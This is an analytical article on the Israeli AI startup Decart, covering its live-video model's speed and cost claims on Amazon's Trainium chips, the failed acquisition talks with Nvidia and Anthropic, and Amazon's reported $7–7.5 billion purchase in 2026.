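The whole model also has to run several times within that interval. Lucy is a diffusion model, so it starts each frame as random noise and cleans it up over several passes, using the camera picture as a guide. With four passes per frame, for instance, each would have at most 8 milliseconds, and encoding the camera picture and decoding the result also take time.

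A live stream fails if the model misses the deadline, but it can also fail when the model is fast enough, because errors build up. To keep details such as a jacket's color consistent, the model uses stored results from the frames it has just made. Flaws in those frames carry over into the next one, which adds its own. If the error grew by 10 percent per frame, it would be about 73 times as large after 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds. If it grew by 2 percent, it would be 2.4 times as large. A modest improvement in each frame can therefore keep a video usable for much longer.

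According to TechBriefly, Dean Leitersdorf told the Wall Street Journal that Decart's video used to last 1.5 to 2 seconds before it "turned to noise". He said Trainium had let Decart run a bigger, smarter model that did not break down so quickly.

The chip can't have been the only reason the videos got longer. Orian Leitersdorf credited new research on how to train the model. Decart had also released Oasis in 2024, when the company still ran everything on Nvidia's GPUs, and people played it for far longer than two seconds. The two-second limit must have applied to a particular model or level of quality.

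Still, the brothers' accounts are compatible. If a chip can produce 100 frames a second and viewers need only 30, the developer can instead run a model that does about three times as much arithmetic per frame. A larger model may make smaller errors, and better training may stop the remaining ones from growing.

### The re:Invent demonstration

Twenty-six days before re:Invent, Amazon invited Dean Leitersdorf to speak there. He told Calcalist that other speakers had a year to prepare. Decart started work on its presentation 12 days before the event. Amazon refused anything that worked "only 99.9% of the time", so the team built 16 backup systems, including one for the loss of an entire Amazon server farm.

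Peter DeSantis, then the AWS executive in charge of computing infrastructure, walked on stage to open the keynote while the screens showed him as a cartoon of Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. Leitersdorf later explained that Decart's model had generated the picture live on Trainium3, and transformed his own appearance the same way. In his separate talk, Orian Leitersdorf turned himself into a lizard on video, put himself in a jungle and then dressed himself in a tuxedo. His video was choppy, which he blamed on the Wi-Fi.

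The demonstrations were good evidence that Decart could edit live video on Trainium3, but nobody ran the same model on Nvidia's hardware to show whether Trainium3 was better than a GPU for the job. The audience had only the speakers' numbers for that comparison. Dean Leitersdorf said Decart was "on a path to" four times as many frames a second as it could get from the best GPUs, and that it was using 80 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

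### "Four times faster at half the cost"

Amazon put the claim more strongly in its Trainium3 announcement, saying Decart was already "achieving 4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs". This was somewhat premature, since TechBriefly reported the same week that Lucy ran at up to 40 frames a second on Trainium2 and that 100 frames a second on Trainium3 was still a goal. A few days later, Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had never got more than 26 frames a second from a GPU and was "approaching 101" on Trainium.

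Those last two figures give a ratio of 3.9, so "four times" is a fair rounding if Decart reached its goal. They are also consistent with Leitersdorf's testimonial on an AWS customer page, where he says the delay fell from 40 milliseconds to 10 in early testing. A system that finishes one frame before starting the next makes 25 frames a second at 40 milliseconds each and 100 at 10. The frame rate and the delay are probably the same measurement expressed in two ways, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

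This gain is useful for live video. GeekRadar points out that at 40 milliseconds per frame the model falls behind a 30-frame-per-second camera, while at 10 it leaves about 23 milliseconds for everything else. Decart has not published the full delay between a person moving and a viewer seeing the movement, which also includes delays from the camera, video compression, the network and the display.

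The cost claim is much vaguer. "Half the cost" could refer to the cost of each frame or to the price of an hour on the chip, and the two are related as follows:

cost per frame = price per hour ÷ frames per hour

Suppose a GPU rents for $4 an hour and makes 25 frames a second, while the Trainium system makes 100. (The $4 is an invented price.)

| | Price per hour | Frames per hour | Cost per million frames |
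|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | $4 | 90,000 | $44 |
| Trainium, at half the cost per frame | $8 | 360,000 | $22 |
| Trainium, at half the price per hour | $2 | 360,000 | $5.60 |

On the second reading, a frame costs one-eighth as much on Trainium as on the GPU. TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2* seems to follow roughly this reading, since it says Decart spends half of what "comparable GPU setups" cost. But Leitersdorf's testimonial points to the first reading, because it claims "2x better cost efficiency", which normally means twice the output per dollar. If so, Decart's Trainium system made four times as many frames per hour as the GPU system, at twice the hourly cost.

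A customer saves even that much only if the hardware stays busy. In the example, one 30-frame stream on the $8 system would cost $8 an hour, twice the price of the GPU. Three streams sharing the system would cost about $2.67 an hour each.

The higher hourly cost also makes it unclear how many chips Decart compared. If it used 80 percent of one Trainium3's eight-bit speed, it got about 2 petaflops. A GPU running the same model a quarter as fast would deliver 0.5 petaflops, or about 25 percent of an H200's peak and 10 percent of a GB300 GPU's. Amazon says elsewhere that 40 to 50 percent counts as well optimized. Either the GPU was handling live video badly, which is quite possible given the trips to main memory that Orian Leitersdorf described, or Decart was using more than one Trainium chip for each GPU. With two chips, an H200 would have been running at 50 percent of its peak, and the hourly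 cost of the Trainium system might well have been double.

Nobody outside the two companies can settle this, because they published neither the number of chips nor the GPU model. They described the GPUs only as "top GPUs" and "state-of-the-art GPUs". The GPU was probably not a GB300, since Amazon (2025) introduced its GB300 servers at the same conference. The companies also left out the video resolution, the number format, the number of simultaneous streams and the baseline software.

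Decart presumably wrote the GPU software itself, and a company that sells optimization should have a decent baseline. But Orian Leitersdorf said Decart had also made design choices in the model to suit Trainium, and a model designed for one chip may run poorly on another. He divided the fourfold gain into a doubling from GPUs to Trainium2 and another from Trainium2 to Trainium3. His brother's figure of 26 frames on GPUs and TechBriefly's figures of 40 on Trainium2 and 100 on Trainium3 would make the gains about 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold. These figures may come from different versions of Lucy, which is another reason the test settings would be useful.

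### Decart's value to Amazon

Amazon had good reason to think highly of Decart's engineers after the partnership. Within months, they had moved a demanding model to an unfamiliar chip, and by their own figures they used far more of the chip's capacity than most developers do.

That skill was valuable because getting full speed from Trainium still took specialists. Joe Rowell of Poolside, which builds AI models for programming, spoke at the same session as Orian Leitersdorf. He said that ordinary PyTorch code might get a model 80 percent of the way. He said he then gradually rewrote parts in NKI and sometimes had to ask Amazon's engineers for a detail he had missed. Rowell had been working with them for about two and a half years.

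Amazon later reported that Odyssey, another startup developing world models, had also reached 80 percent on Trainium3 with very little help from Amazon. Odyssey's result appears in an article about training, where a chip can process large batches with no deadline for each frame, so Decart's figure for live video is more impressive. But Odyssey's success suggests that Decart's was partly due to the chip and Amazon's own tools.

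Decart was probably much less important as a buyer of chips. Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist that it had become one of Amazon's largest AI-chip customers, after Anthropic. But Anthropic was using almost a million Trainium2 chips, and Decart had raised only a little over $150 million in its history, so Decart must have been using far fewer.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other customers. Most of them run language models, whose memory traffic during text generation comes mainly from loading parameters. Even at four bits each, 70 billion parameters would take up more than a thousand times the fast memory of one Trainium3 core. Keeping intermediate results in fast memory, which helped Lucy so much, would save a smaller share of memory traffic for these models.

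At the session where Orian Leitersdorf spoke, Colin Brace, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said that Anthropic's Claude models, a more typical workload than Decart's, generated 1.4 times as many tokens a second on Trainium2, averaged over several kinds of task. He did not say which chip he was comparing it with. If it was a GPU, the gain was well short of the doubling that Decart reported on Trainium2.

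## Nvidia's offer and Anthropic's abandoned $6 billion bid

Two other companies tried to buy Decart before Amazon's talks came to light. Nvidia had made an offer by August 2026, which the founders turned down. They preferred Anthropic, which negotiated for several weeks, inspected the company and then withdrew. Nearly everything known about these talks comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press, because the companies would not comment.

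### Nvidia's offer

News of a possible sale broke on August 10. Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) reported that Decart was negotiating after receiving offers of about $5 billion, one of them probably from Nvidia. According to NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": израильский стартап Decart отказал NVIDIA ради "более крупного инвестора"* (2026), Calcalist reported that morning that Decart had broken off talks with Nvidia and was negotiating with a "larger international player" for $6 billion to $7 billion.

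Nvidia was already a shareholder when it made its offer, having invested in the May funding round. Globes wrote in August that Decart was still examining the offer. Some later summaries make this order unclear. *Amazon in talks to buy Decart for about $7bn, WSJ reports* (Dina, 2026), for example, describes the May round and then says the founders "had earlier turned down a higher offer from Nvidia", which makes it sound as though Nvidia took a small stake after failing to buy the whole company.

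On August 16, Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) put Nvidia's offer at $7 billion to $8 billion, above the $5 billion reported six days earlier. Nvidia may have raised its bid, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

Accounts also differ on whether a rival outbid Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *Amazon In Talks To Buy Israeli AI Startup Decart* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia's talks failed after higher offers emerged. Globes reported that Nvidia offered more than Anthropic, but that the founders refused because they wanted Anthropic shares before the company went public. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia first offered about $5 billion and raised its offer after a competitor appeared, but neither outlet describes this. The Jewish Press' *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (2026) supports Globes' account and adds that Sequoia,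 one of Decart's main investors, also preferred Anthropic.

Globes compared Decart with Run:ai and Deci AI, two Israeli companies that Nvidia had bought two years earlier and whose technology also gets more out of AI chips. Nvidia also had reason to care who owned DOS, which makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia's hardware. But some market sources told Globes they doubted that anyone intended to buy Decart, given its low sales and its changes of product. They thought any buyer would want the engineers more than the products.

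After Anthropic withdrew, Decart went back to Nvidia, which declined to reopen the talks, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026). The article doesn't say why. Globes had doubted in September that Nvidia would return. *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) noted that Nvidia had just paid $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and might not be able to make another purchase at the price Decart wanted.

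### Anthropic's talks, August to September 2026

The press at first guessed wrong about the "larger international player". Calcalist thought Elon Musk's SpaceX was the most likely bidder, and also named Amazon and the Dutch cloud company Nebius as candidates. Its main evidence for SpaceX, repeated in Kolirin's *Elon Musk's SpaceX considering a multi-billion-dollar buyout of Israeli AI startup* (2026), was that Musk had posted "wow" after trying Oasis in 2024 and had kept in touch with Dean Leitersdorf since. Musk replied "fake news" to a post about the report, according to Globes' *אילון מאסק מכחיש את הדיווח בכלכליסט* (2026). Two days later, i24NEWS, in *Anthropic in negotiations to acquire Israeli Decart AI for $6 billion* (2026), and other outlets were reporting that the bidder was Anthropic.

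| Date (2026) | What the press reported | Price |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Decart is considering offers, one probably from Nvidia (Globes) | about $5 billion |
| August 10 | Decart has left the Nvidia talks for a larger company (Calcalist) | $6–7 billion |
| August 13 | Anthropic is negotiating to buy Decart (Bloomberg) | about $6 billion |
| August 16 | The deal is in its final stages (Globes) | at most $6 billion |
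| by August 24 | The two companies are exchanging advanced drafts of a contract (Calcalist) | about $7 billion |
| September 8 | Anthropic has withdrawn after due diligence (Bloomberg) | about $6 billion |

Only Calcalist reported the $7 billion figure, in late August. The safer figure is $6 billion, because Bloomberg still reported about that amount after the talks had ended and Globes described it as Anthropic's upper limit. That was about 50 percent more than Decart's valuation of nearly $4 billion in May.

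Anthropic and Decart signed a letter of intent at some point, according to Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026). Such a letter records the main terms of a proposed deal, usually without obliging either side to complete it. It normally comes before due diligence, the buyer's inspection of the technology, finances and contracts. Anthropic had not signed a purchase contract by the time it finished due diligence, so it could withdraw without paying Decart compensation.

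According to an AI-generated TMTPost article, Decart's team was to join Anthropic's inference and performance group, where its engineers would have worked on the cost and speed of running Claude. This is plausible because Decart's optimization engineers already did this kind of work, but the claim needs a better source.

Colliander (2026), in *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*, reports that Anthropic's largest known acquisition until then had cost $400 million, for a team of fewer than ten people. At $6 billion, Decart would have cost 15 times as much. The gap per employee is much smaller. The earlier deal cost more than $40 million per employee, and Decart, which had about 100 employees according to i24NEWS, would have cost around $60 million.

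### Why Anthropic wanted the software

Optimization software is worth more to a company with a bigger computing bill. If it lets every chip do a fraction *g* more work, the company can produce the same output with fewer chips:

annual saving = computing bill × g ÷ (1 + g)

If a company spent a hypothetical $20 billion a year on computing, software that added 5 percent to each chip's output would save it about $950 million a year, and a $6 billion purchase would take more than six years to pay for itself. A 30 percent gain would save $4.6 billion a year, and the purchase would pay for itself in about 16 months. The example roughly follows an argument by Reuters Breakingviews, summarized in The Jewish Press, that modest efficiency gains could be worth billions to a company of this size.

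The value of Decart's technology to Anthropic depended on how much it could improve on what Anthropic's own engineers could already do. Decart advertised its gains as multiples of unnamed baselines, so they don't show how large that improvement would be. Anthropic had spent years tuning Claude for several kinds of chip, so Decart would have had to beat some of the most heavily optimized code in the industry. Due diligence was the obvious time to test this.

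Anthropic was also short of computing power, and JRJ reports that the purchase was meant to help it serve more demand with its existing infrastructure. A company that is turning customers away can use efficiency gains to sell more instead of cutting its computing costs, without waiting for a new data center.

Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) considered DOS's support for several makers' chips especially valuable. Anthropic ran Claude on more than one kind of chip, and with DOS it could have moved work to whichever had spare capacity. Globes also suggested that DOS would help Anthropic appeal to businesses that use a variety of processors. That seems less convincing, since Anthropic's customers pay for access to Claude and generally don't run it on their own chips.

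The same article proposed that Decart's world models could take Anthropic into robotics. Colliander disagrees, writing that Anthropic wanted the optimization software and had no plan to enter a new product category. His view fits the reported plan for the team better, and it also fits Globes's own reporting on Decart's finances. Globes wrote that Decart had struggled to earn stable revenue from its models, got most of its income from optimization, and was spending tens of millions of dollars on chips and server space. Globes concluded that the founders and investors had realized they needed to sell.

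### Payment in shares

Globes estimated that Anthropic would pay only a few hundred million dollars in cash and the rest in its own shares. This would have let Anthropic, which had heavy computing costs, keep its cash for chips and data centers while giving up only a very small stake. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring, according to TMTPost, and $6 billion is about 0.6 percent of that. It is 0.3 percent of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic hoped for when it listed.

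Decart's founders would have received about $3.8 billion from Anthropic for their 64 percent of the company, against $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion from Nvidia if Globes' estimate of that offer was right. Accepting Anthropic's bid would therefore have meant betting that its shares would rise. If the bid included $300 million in cash and $5.7 billion in shares, the shares would have had to rise by 18 to 35 percent to match Nvidia's offer.

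Whether that was a good bet depended on the valuation at which Anthropic issued the shares, and the reports don't give one. If it was $965 billion, a listing at $2 trillion would have roughly doubled the shares' value, to nearly $12 billion, and Nvidia's offer would have looked poor. If Anthropic had already priced them at $2 trillion, the listing itself would have added nothing. Anthropic would have had to reach a value of about $2.4 trillion to $2.7 trillion before the founders did as well as they would have with Nvidia. (Both sums leave out any new shares Anthropic might have sold along the way.)

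The listing also mattered because listed shares have a market price and a steady supply of buyers, while shares in a private company are hard to sell. Existing shareholders often cannot sell for a set period after a new listing, known as a lock-up, but a founder at least knows when it ends.

Tax made this more pressing. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer, told Globes that Israel taxes sellers on shares they receive even if they cannot yet turn them into cash, although the law allows them to postpone the tax under certain conditions. Globes put the founders' potential bill at 4.2 billion shekels (around $1.3 billion) on shares worth about 12 billion shekels. The deal included only a few hundred million dollars in cash, which the founders would have had to share with other shareholders. Without a postponement, they could have owed far more in tax than they received in cash.

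### Explanations for the withdrawal

Bloomberg reported on September 8 that Anthropic had decided against the purchase. It cited people familiar with the matter, and both companies declined to comment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart*. Colliander notes that Bloomberg did not say why the deal failed. More than two months later, i24NEWS reported that the reasons had still not been publicly established.

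The best-sourced explanation for the abandoned bid is a dispute over where the team would work. People close to Decart told Globes that Anthropic was enthusiastic about the technology but insisted on moving the center of operations to San Francisco. Anthropic planned to bring the roughly 100 people at Decart's development center in Israel to California through personal agreements, and it may have wanted to transfer the intellectual property too. The Leitersdorf brothers and Shalev preferred to stay in Tel Aviv and refused.

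These sources knew about the talks but were on the seller's side, and a refusal to leave Tel Aviv would look much better to the next buyer than technology that had failed an inspection. Anthropic has not given its version. Dina later repeated the refusal as fact without mentioning who had supplied the claim. The sources' account is compatible with Bloomberg's, since Anthropic could have ended the talks because the founders would not move.

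The Jerusalem Post wrote that the purchase was expected to give Anthropic its first development center in Israel. If Decart's founders expected that too, while Anthropic expected to empty the Tel Aviv office, the two sides could easily have agreed on a price and then disagreed over individual contracts.

Commentators also suggested that Anthropic abandoned the bid because of its approaching listing. Colliander argues that a company about to sell shares to the public wants to show low costs and discipline in its acquisitions, and that buying Decart would have helped Anthropic with costs but made it harder to show discipline. TMTPost similarly argues that investors reading the prospectus would have asked what revenue supported the price and how much of it was goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the identifiable assets. For a young software company, goodwill could have been very large.

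It is reasonable to think the listing led Anthropic to withdraw, but this is inferred from the timing. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing on June 1, more than two months before its talks with Decart became public, so it knew about the coming scrutiny when it made its bid. The listing can explain the withdrawal only if something changed after the bid, such as the timetable or Anthropic's opinion of Decart.

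Globes mentioned another theory in the market, that Anthropic worried its share price would fall after the listing if shareholders began to sell. Decart's owners would have held around 0.3 percent of a $2 trillion company, so even if they had all sold at the first opportunity, the effect on the price would probably have been small.

The remaining possible explanation is that Anthropic had doubts about Decart itself. Globes listed several possibilities: the technology may have impressed Anthropic less on closer inspection, Anthropic may have decided it could build something similar or buy a cheaper company, or Decart's business may have been too small. The article attributes these ideas to Bloomberg, which is hard to reconcile with Colliander's account. Whatever their source, they are speculation. The headline says due diligence derailed the deal, and a subheading refers to a surprise, but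 the text doesn't identify any problem that Anthropic found.

The timing gives these doubts some support, but it fits the dispute over Tel Aviv equally well. Anthropic withdrew after seeing the code and the accounts, when a buyer would normally discover that a product was weaker than advertised. The two sides would also have been settling the employment contracts at that stage.

### Decart's position after the withdrawal

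One of Bloomberg's sources said the two companies might still work together, and Anthropic could have become an investor in Decart or a customer. If Anthropic was seriously considering a license for DOS, it must have seen some value in the software, and it may have concluded that it could get most of the benefit without paying $6 billion for the company. But people often mention future cooperation when a deal collapses, and such statements aren't binding.

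Other potential buyers of Decart had to take the withdrawal seriously, because Anthropic had seen figures that outsiders had not and decided not to buy on the terms available. How much the withdrawal should have lowered their estimates of Decart's value depends on the reason for it. If the talks ended because the founders refused to move, the withdrawal was almost no evidence about the software, and a buyer willing to keep the team in Tel Aviv could ignore it. If Anthropic found that DOS barely improved on Anthropic's own code, the withdrawal was a worse sign, but mainly for buyers whose engineers were as good as Anthropic's.

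Anthropic's $6 billion bid was also a poor guide to a fair cash price. Decart's founders had agreed to take it in shares they expected to rise, after apparently refusing a larger sum from Nvidia. They must have thought the shares were worth more than $6 billion, so they had no obvious reason to accept that amount in cash from another buyer.

Decart had two bidders in August but had lost both by the autumn, which weakened its bargaining position. Globes' *בחרו באנתרופיק* (2026), published the day after Bloomberg's report, called the choice of Anthropic a gamble that had gone wrong at the last minute and warned that Decart might struggle to find new buyers. Amazon was the only one of the three companies Calcalist had named on August 10 that was already working with Decart.

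## The October 11 report and its terms

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of Amazon's talks with Decart on Sunday, October 11, 2026. Kate Clark and Lauren Thomas wrote the story, according to Dina, and attributed it to "people familiar with the matter". They reported a price of about $7 billion and said a deal could come soon, unless the talks fell apart or another buyer stepped in.

The Journal also reported that AWS had offered Decart early access to Trainium in 2025 after meeting the founders, who impressed the AWS representatives, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon reportedly weighs $7B startup acquisition as AI spending accelerates* (2026).

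Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Its first story, carried in The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026), had no response from either company. Reuters updated the story a few hours later, and Business Standard's *Amazon in talks to acquire AI startup Decart for around $7 billion* (2026) adds that Amazon declined to comment outside regular business hours. Decart still had not replied. Amazon's refusal to comment and Decart's silence are not evidence for or against the report, since companies rarely discuss unsigned deals and it was Sunday night in the United States.

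Most stories over the next two days repeated the Journal's claims, so they don't count as separate confirmation. Some also made the deal sound more certain. The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon nears $7 billion deal for Israeli AI start-up Decart* changed "in talks" to "nears", and Globes' *Amazon in talks to buy Israel's Decart at $7b valuation* (2026) said the two sides should sign shortly. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon in talks with AI startup Decart over possible $7B acquisition*, thought the deal might be done within days and gave the price as "up to $7 billion", which makes a rough estimate sound like a maximum. The Business Standard version garbled one of the conditions, saying a deal could happen soon if "another suitor emerges".

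A buyer in advanced talks often asks the seller not to negotiate with anyone else for a few weeks. The report allowed that another suitor could still step in, so Decart may not have agreed to this, or the Journal's sources may not have known that it had. Having just lost two bidders, Decart had an obvious interest in letting other buyers know about the talks, but it is not known which side spoke to the Journal.

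### What the report left open

Reuters, Wheatley and Globes all summarized the Journal's article, and their summaries leave out most of the terms that decide what a deal is worth:

- Whether Amazon would pay in cash or in shares. This mattered less than it had with Anthropic, because Amazon's shares already trade on a stock exchange.
- Whether Amazon would buy the whole company. The coverage assumed that it would, which turned out to be wrong.
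- Whether the founders had to stay, and for how long. A buyer that mainly wants a team usually holds back part of the money until the team has stayed for some years.
- Where the team would work. The founders had reportedly refused Anthropic's demand to leave Tel Aviv and might have refused Amazon too.
- Whether the $7 billion included the money in Decart's bank account. Decart had raised $300 million only five months earlier. If it still had all of that, Amazon would really have been paying about $6.7 billion for the business.

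### The price

Globes reported a 75 percent increase since May, which matches a rise from $4 billion to $7 billion. The May valuation was slightly under $4 billion, so the actual increase would have been slightly larger. From $3.9 billion, for example, it would have been 79 percent.

The May figure is also thinly sourced. According to The Straits Times, the Journal took it from PitchBook, which keeps a database of private investments. Fortune (2026) had credited the same figure to the Journal in August. Both figures in the 75 percent comparison therefore reached many readers through the Journal.

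If the figures are right, the investors who put in $300 million in May stood to make about $225 million in five months, leaving aside any special terms on their shares. Nvidia, one of those investors, would have profited from the sale of Decart to a competitor.

Amazon's reported price was also about 17 percent above the $6 billion that Anthropic had discussed. Since Anthropic would have paid mostly in shares, a better comparison may be the $7 billion to $8 billion that Globes estimated Nvidia had offered. The founders had refused that offer, and by October they were discussing a price near the low end of that range. This was a surprisingly good result for a company with no other known bidder.

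Decart's revenue is secret, so the price can't be checked in the usual way, by dividing it by annual revenue. The nearest thing to a revenue figure is in Technion's *Meet The First AI Unicorn In Israel!* (2025), an August notice from the computer science faculty where Dean Leitersdorf studied. The faculty wrote that Decart's work on speeding up GPUs was bringing in "tens of millions of dollars".

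Taken literally, that could be from $20 million to $90 million. If it was an annual figure, $7 billion would be 78 to 350 times as much, an enormous multiple for any company. But the notice was 14 months old when the talks came to light, and the figure covers only one of Decart's two sources of revenue. If total revenue had since reached $500 million a year, the multiple would have been 14. Without the accounts, nobody outside the talks could tell whether Decart's business had grown enough to make the price high rather than extreme.

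CTech's *Decart*, a list of the outlet's stories about the company, puts the team at roughly 100 people in August 2026, which makes the price about $70 million per employee. Globes once wrote of "hundreds of employees", and with 200 the price would be $35 million each. The $70 million estimate is more likely, since i24NEWS also counted about 100 people.

### Comparison with earlier acquisitions

Amazon has seldom spent as much on a company as the $7 billion Decart would have cost. It bought the grocery chain Whole Foods for $13.7 billion in 2017 and agreed to pay $8.45 billion for the film studio MGM in 2021. In 2022 it agreed to buy One Medical, a chain of doctors' offices, for $3.9 billion.

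Whole Foods, with more than 460 stores, and MGM, with about 4,000 films, had far more assets that an accountant could value than Decart did. Nearly all of Decart's value was in its software and the people who wrote it, and those people could leave.

Globes expected the sale to be among the largest in the history of Israel's technology industry. In 2019, Nvidia agreed to pay almost the same price, $6.9 billion, for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. Mellanox had been in business for 20 years, compared with three for Decart, and had sales of more than $1 billion a year, so Nvidia paid between six and seven times revenue.

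### First reactions

The Israeli press treated the talks as a major national story. A Hebrew commentary in Globes on October 12 argued that the deal could give Amazon the leap forward it needed. It also said the negotiations had sped up because of a very large deal between Nvidia and AMD, another maker of AI chips. Reuters did not mention this link in its stories on the talks, so this explanation for the timing needs a second source.

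KIRO 7 in Seattle, where Amazon is based, presented the talks as part of the company's accelerating spending on AI. Wheatley, writing for the trade press, thought DOS could be very useful to AWS.

The news was unlikely to move Amazon's share price much. Amazon has more than 10 billion shares, so $7 billion comes to less than 70 cents a share. Even if investors had thought Decart was worthless, a drop of that size would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price changes.

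### From mid-October to November 22

Wheatley thought the deal might take days, but it took six weeks. On November 19, Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) described the negotiations as "protracted" and predicted that they would end before Thanksgiving, November 26. It also predicted that Amazon would then present the deal at its re:Invent conference, starting on November 30.

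The same article reported that Amazon would pay more than $7 billion in cash and shares, with some of the money dependent on meeting targets over five years. It also reported that the three founders had agreed to stay for the full five years.

Globes' sources also said that the person running the talks for Amazon was Nafea Bshara, a vice president who co-founded Annapurna Labs and still heads it. Bshara was born in Haifa and studied at the Technion, as Dean Leitersdorf later did. His role suggests that Amazon's chip business, rather than its video or shopping businesses, wanted Decart.

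*Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes more details that Calcalist published that week. The article is second-hand, so its details deserve some caution, but its account of the founders' terms agrees with Globes and adds to it. Amazon would hold back a significant part of the payment until the five years were over, and the founders had promised not to start a competing business.

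Faisal also cites Calcalist's explanation for the delay, which is that the two sides had changed the legal structure of the deal. This slowed the talks for several weeks, and they settled most of the remaining issues in the week before the article. Faisal does not say what the change was, but the explanation is plausible because Amazon ended up buying selected technology and hiring the team. Switching to that arrangement from a purchase of the whole company would have forced the lawyers to redo much of the contract, including what Amazon was taking, what happened to the rest, and how shareholders would be paid.

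On Saturday, November 21, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was close to buying Decart for $7.5 billion. *Amazon steht laut FT vor Decart-Kauf für 6,8 Milliarden Euro* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed the report in Germany the same day. Faisal writes that the technology news site The Information gave the same price, and that the Financial Times reported an announcement could come as early as the following week, though the talks might still fail.

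| Reported price | Date and original source | Compared with $4 billion in May | Compared with Anthropic's $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $5.5 billion | Amazon's offer in October (Calcalist) | 38% more | 8% less |
| about $7 billion | October 11 (Wall Street Journal) | 75% more | 17% more |
| over $7 billion | November 19 (Globes) | over 75% more | over 17% more |
| about $7.5 billion | November 21 (Financial Times) | 88% more | 25% more |

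There is only weak evidence for Faisal's conclusion that the price "climbed steadily". Calcalist reported that the deal was worth more than $7 billion and that earnouts (extra payments the buyer makes only if the business or its staff meet agreed targets) could bring it to nearly $7.5 billion. The Journal may therefore have reported the price without the earnouts and the Financial Times the price with them, so Amazon may not have raised its offer between October and November.

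The $5.5 billion offer is harder to explain. Faisal dates it only to October, and by October 11 the Journal's sources were already talking about $7 billion. Amazon could have made a low first offer at the start of the month and raised it by more than a quarter within days. A low first offer would fit Decart's weak position after Anthropic's withdrawal. But the Journal's sources may instead have counted payments that Calcalist's sources left out, or one of the figures may be wrong.

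The delayed payments also make the total look larger than it is. The reports don't give the actual split, but if Amazon paid $5 billion at once and $2 billion after five years, the later payment would be worth about $1.36 billion today at an interest rate of 8 percent, and the whole deal about $6.4 billion rather than $7 billion. The founders would also lose some of the money if they left early or missed their targets. Amazon's offer was therefore probably worth less to them than the headline price, though this discount wouldn't have applied to investors who were paid at once.

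By November 22, press reports had answered several questions left open in October, but neither Globes nor Faisal had said where the team would work or whether Amazon was still buying the whole company. Amazon and Decart had not commented and, as far as outsiders knew, had not signed anything. Amazon announced the agreement the next day.

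## Why Amazon would pay $7 billion for Decart

Amazon said it expects Decart's technology to help it "further optimize its inference" and to improve the performance of its own chips, so that more customers can train and run models faster and at lower cost. Analysts and journalists have suggested other reasons: DOS could make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, engineers like Decart's are hard to find, and Amazon may have wanted to keep those engineers away from competitors.

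How much any of these is worth depends on how many AI chips Amazon runs and who uses them.

### Amazon's spending and Trainium's customers

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of the money is for AI data centers, but some is for robots and satellites. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects a significant increase in 2027 (Wallstreetcn, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！*). At the 2026 rate, $7.5 billion is about 12 days of capital spending.

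Amazon's capital spending is more than the cash its operations bring in. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its cloud business, AWS, is very profitable. In the third quarter, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion, 39 percent more than a year before, and operating income of $17.8 billion.

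Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. That is about 2.25 million chips a year. Many of them must be Nvidia's, since Amazon plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs.

Amazon's custom chip business has passed an annual revenue run rate (revenue from a short period, projected over a year) of $25 billion, according to the same page. This is the best available figure for Trainium's revenue, but a poor one, because it covers all of Amazon's own chips. Graviton, the general-purpose processor, has more than 130,000 customers and may account for a large part of that revenue.

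Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium have grown much faster. 陆 (2026) reported in *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速* that they rose more than twentyfold in a year, as did those for Graviton. Commitments are contracts for future years, so a few very large customers can multiply them without a similar jump in current revenue.

Anthropic is the largest known customer. In late October 2025, AWS announced that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic, and said it expected the number to reach a million by the end of the year. OpenAI, the other very large customer, agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS, and Amazon says OpenAI will use Trainium. The addition averages $12.5 billion a year, though only part of that may go to Trainium. Meta and Uber are reportedly also customers for Amazon's chips. Amazon says Uber is piloting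 Trainium3 for training.

Amazon itself uses Trainium heavily. Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to AI models, runs most of its inference on the chip, and the number of tokens it processes grew nearly seventeenfold in a year.

Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes their orders weaker evidence of Trainium's appeal. Amazon's commitment to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI ends if the two companies' cloud agreement ends, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. A company that has no such ties and already runs its models on Nvidia's chips is harder to win as a customer.

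### Easier moves from Nvidia's chips

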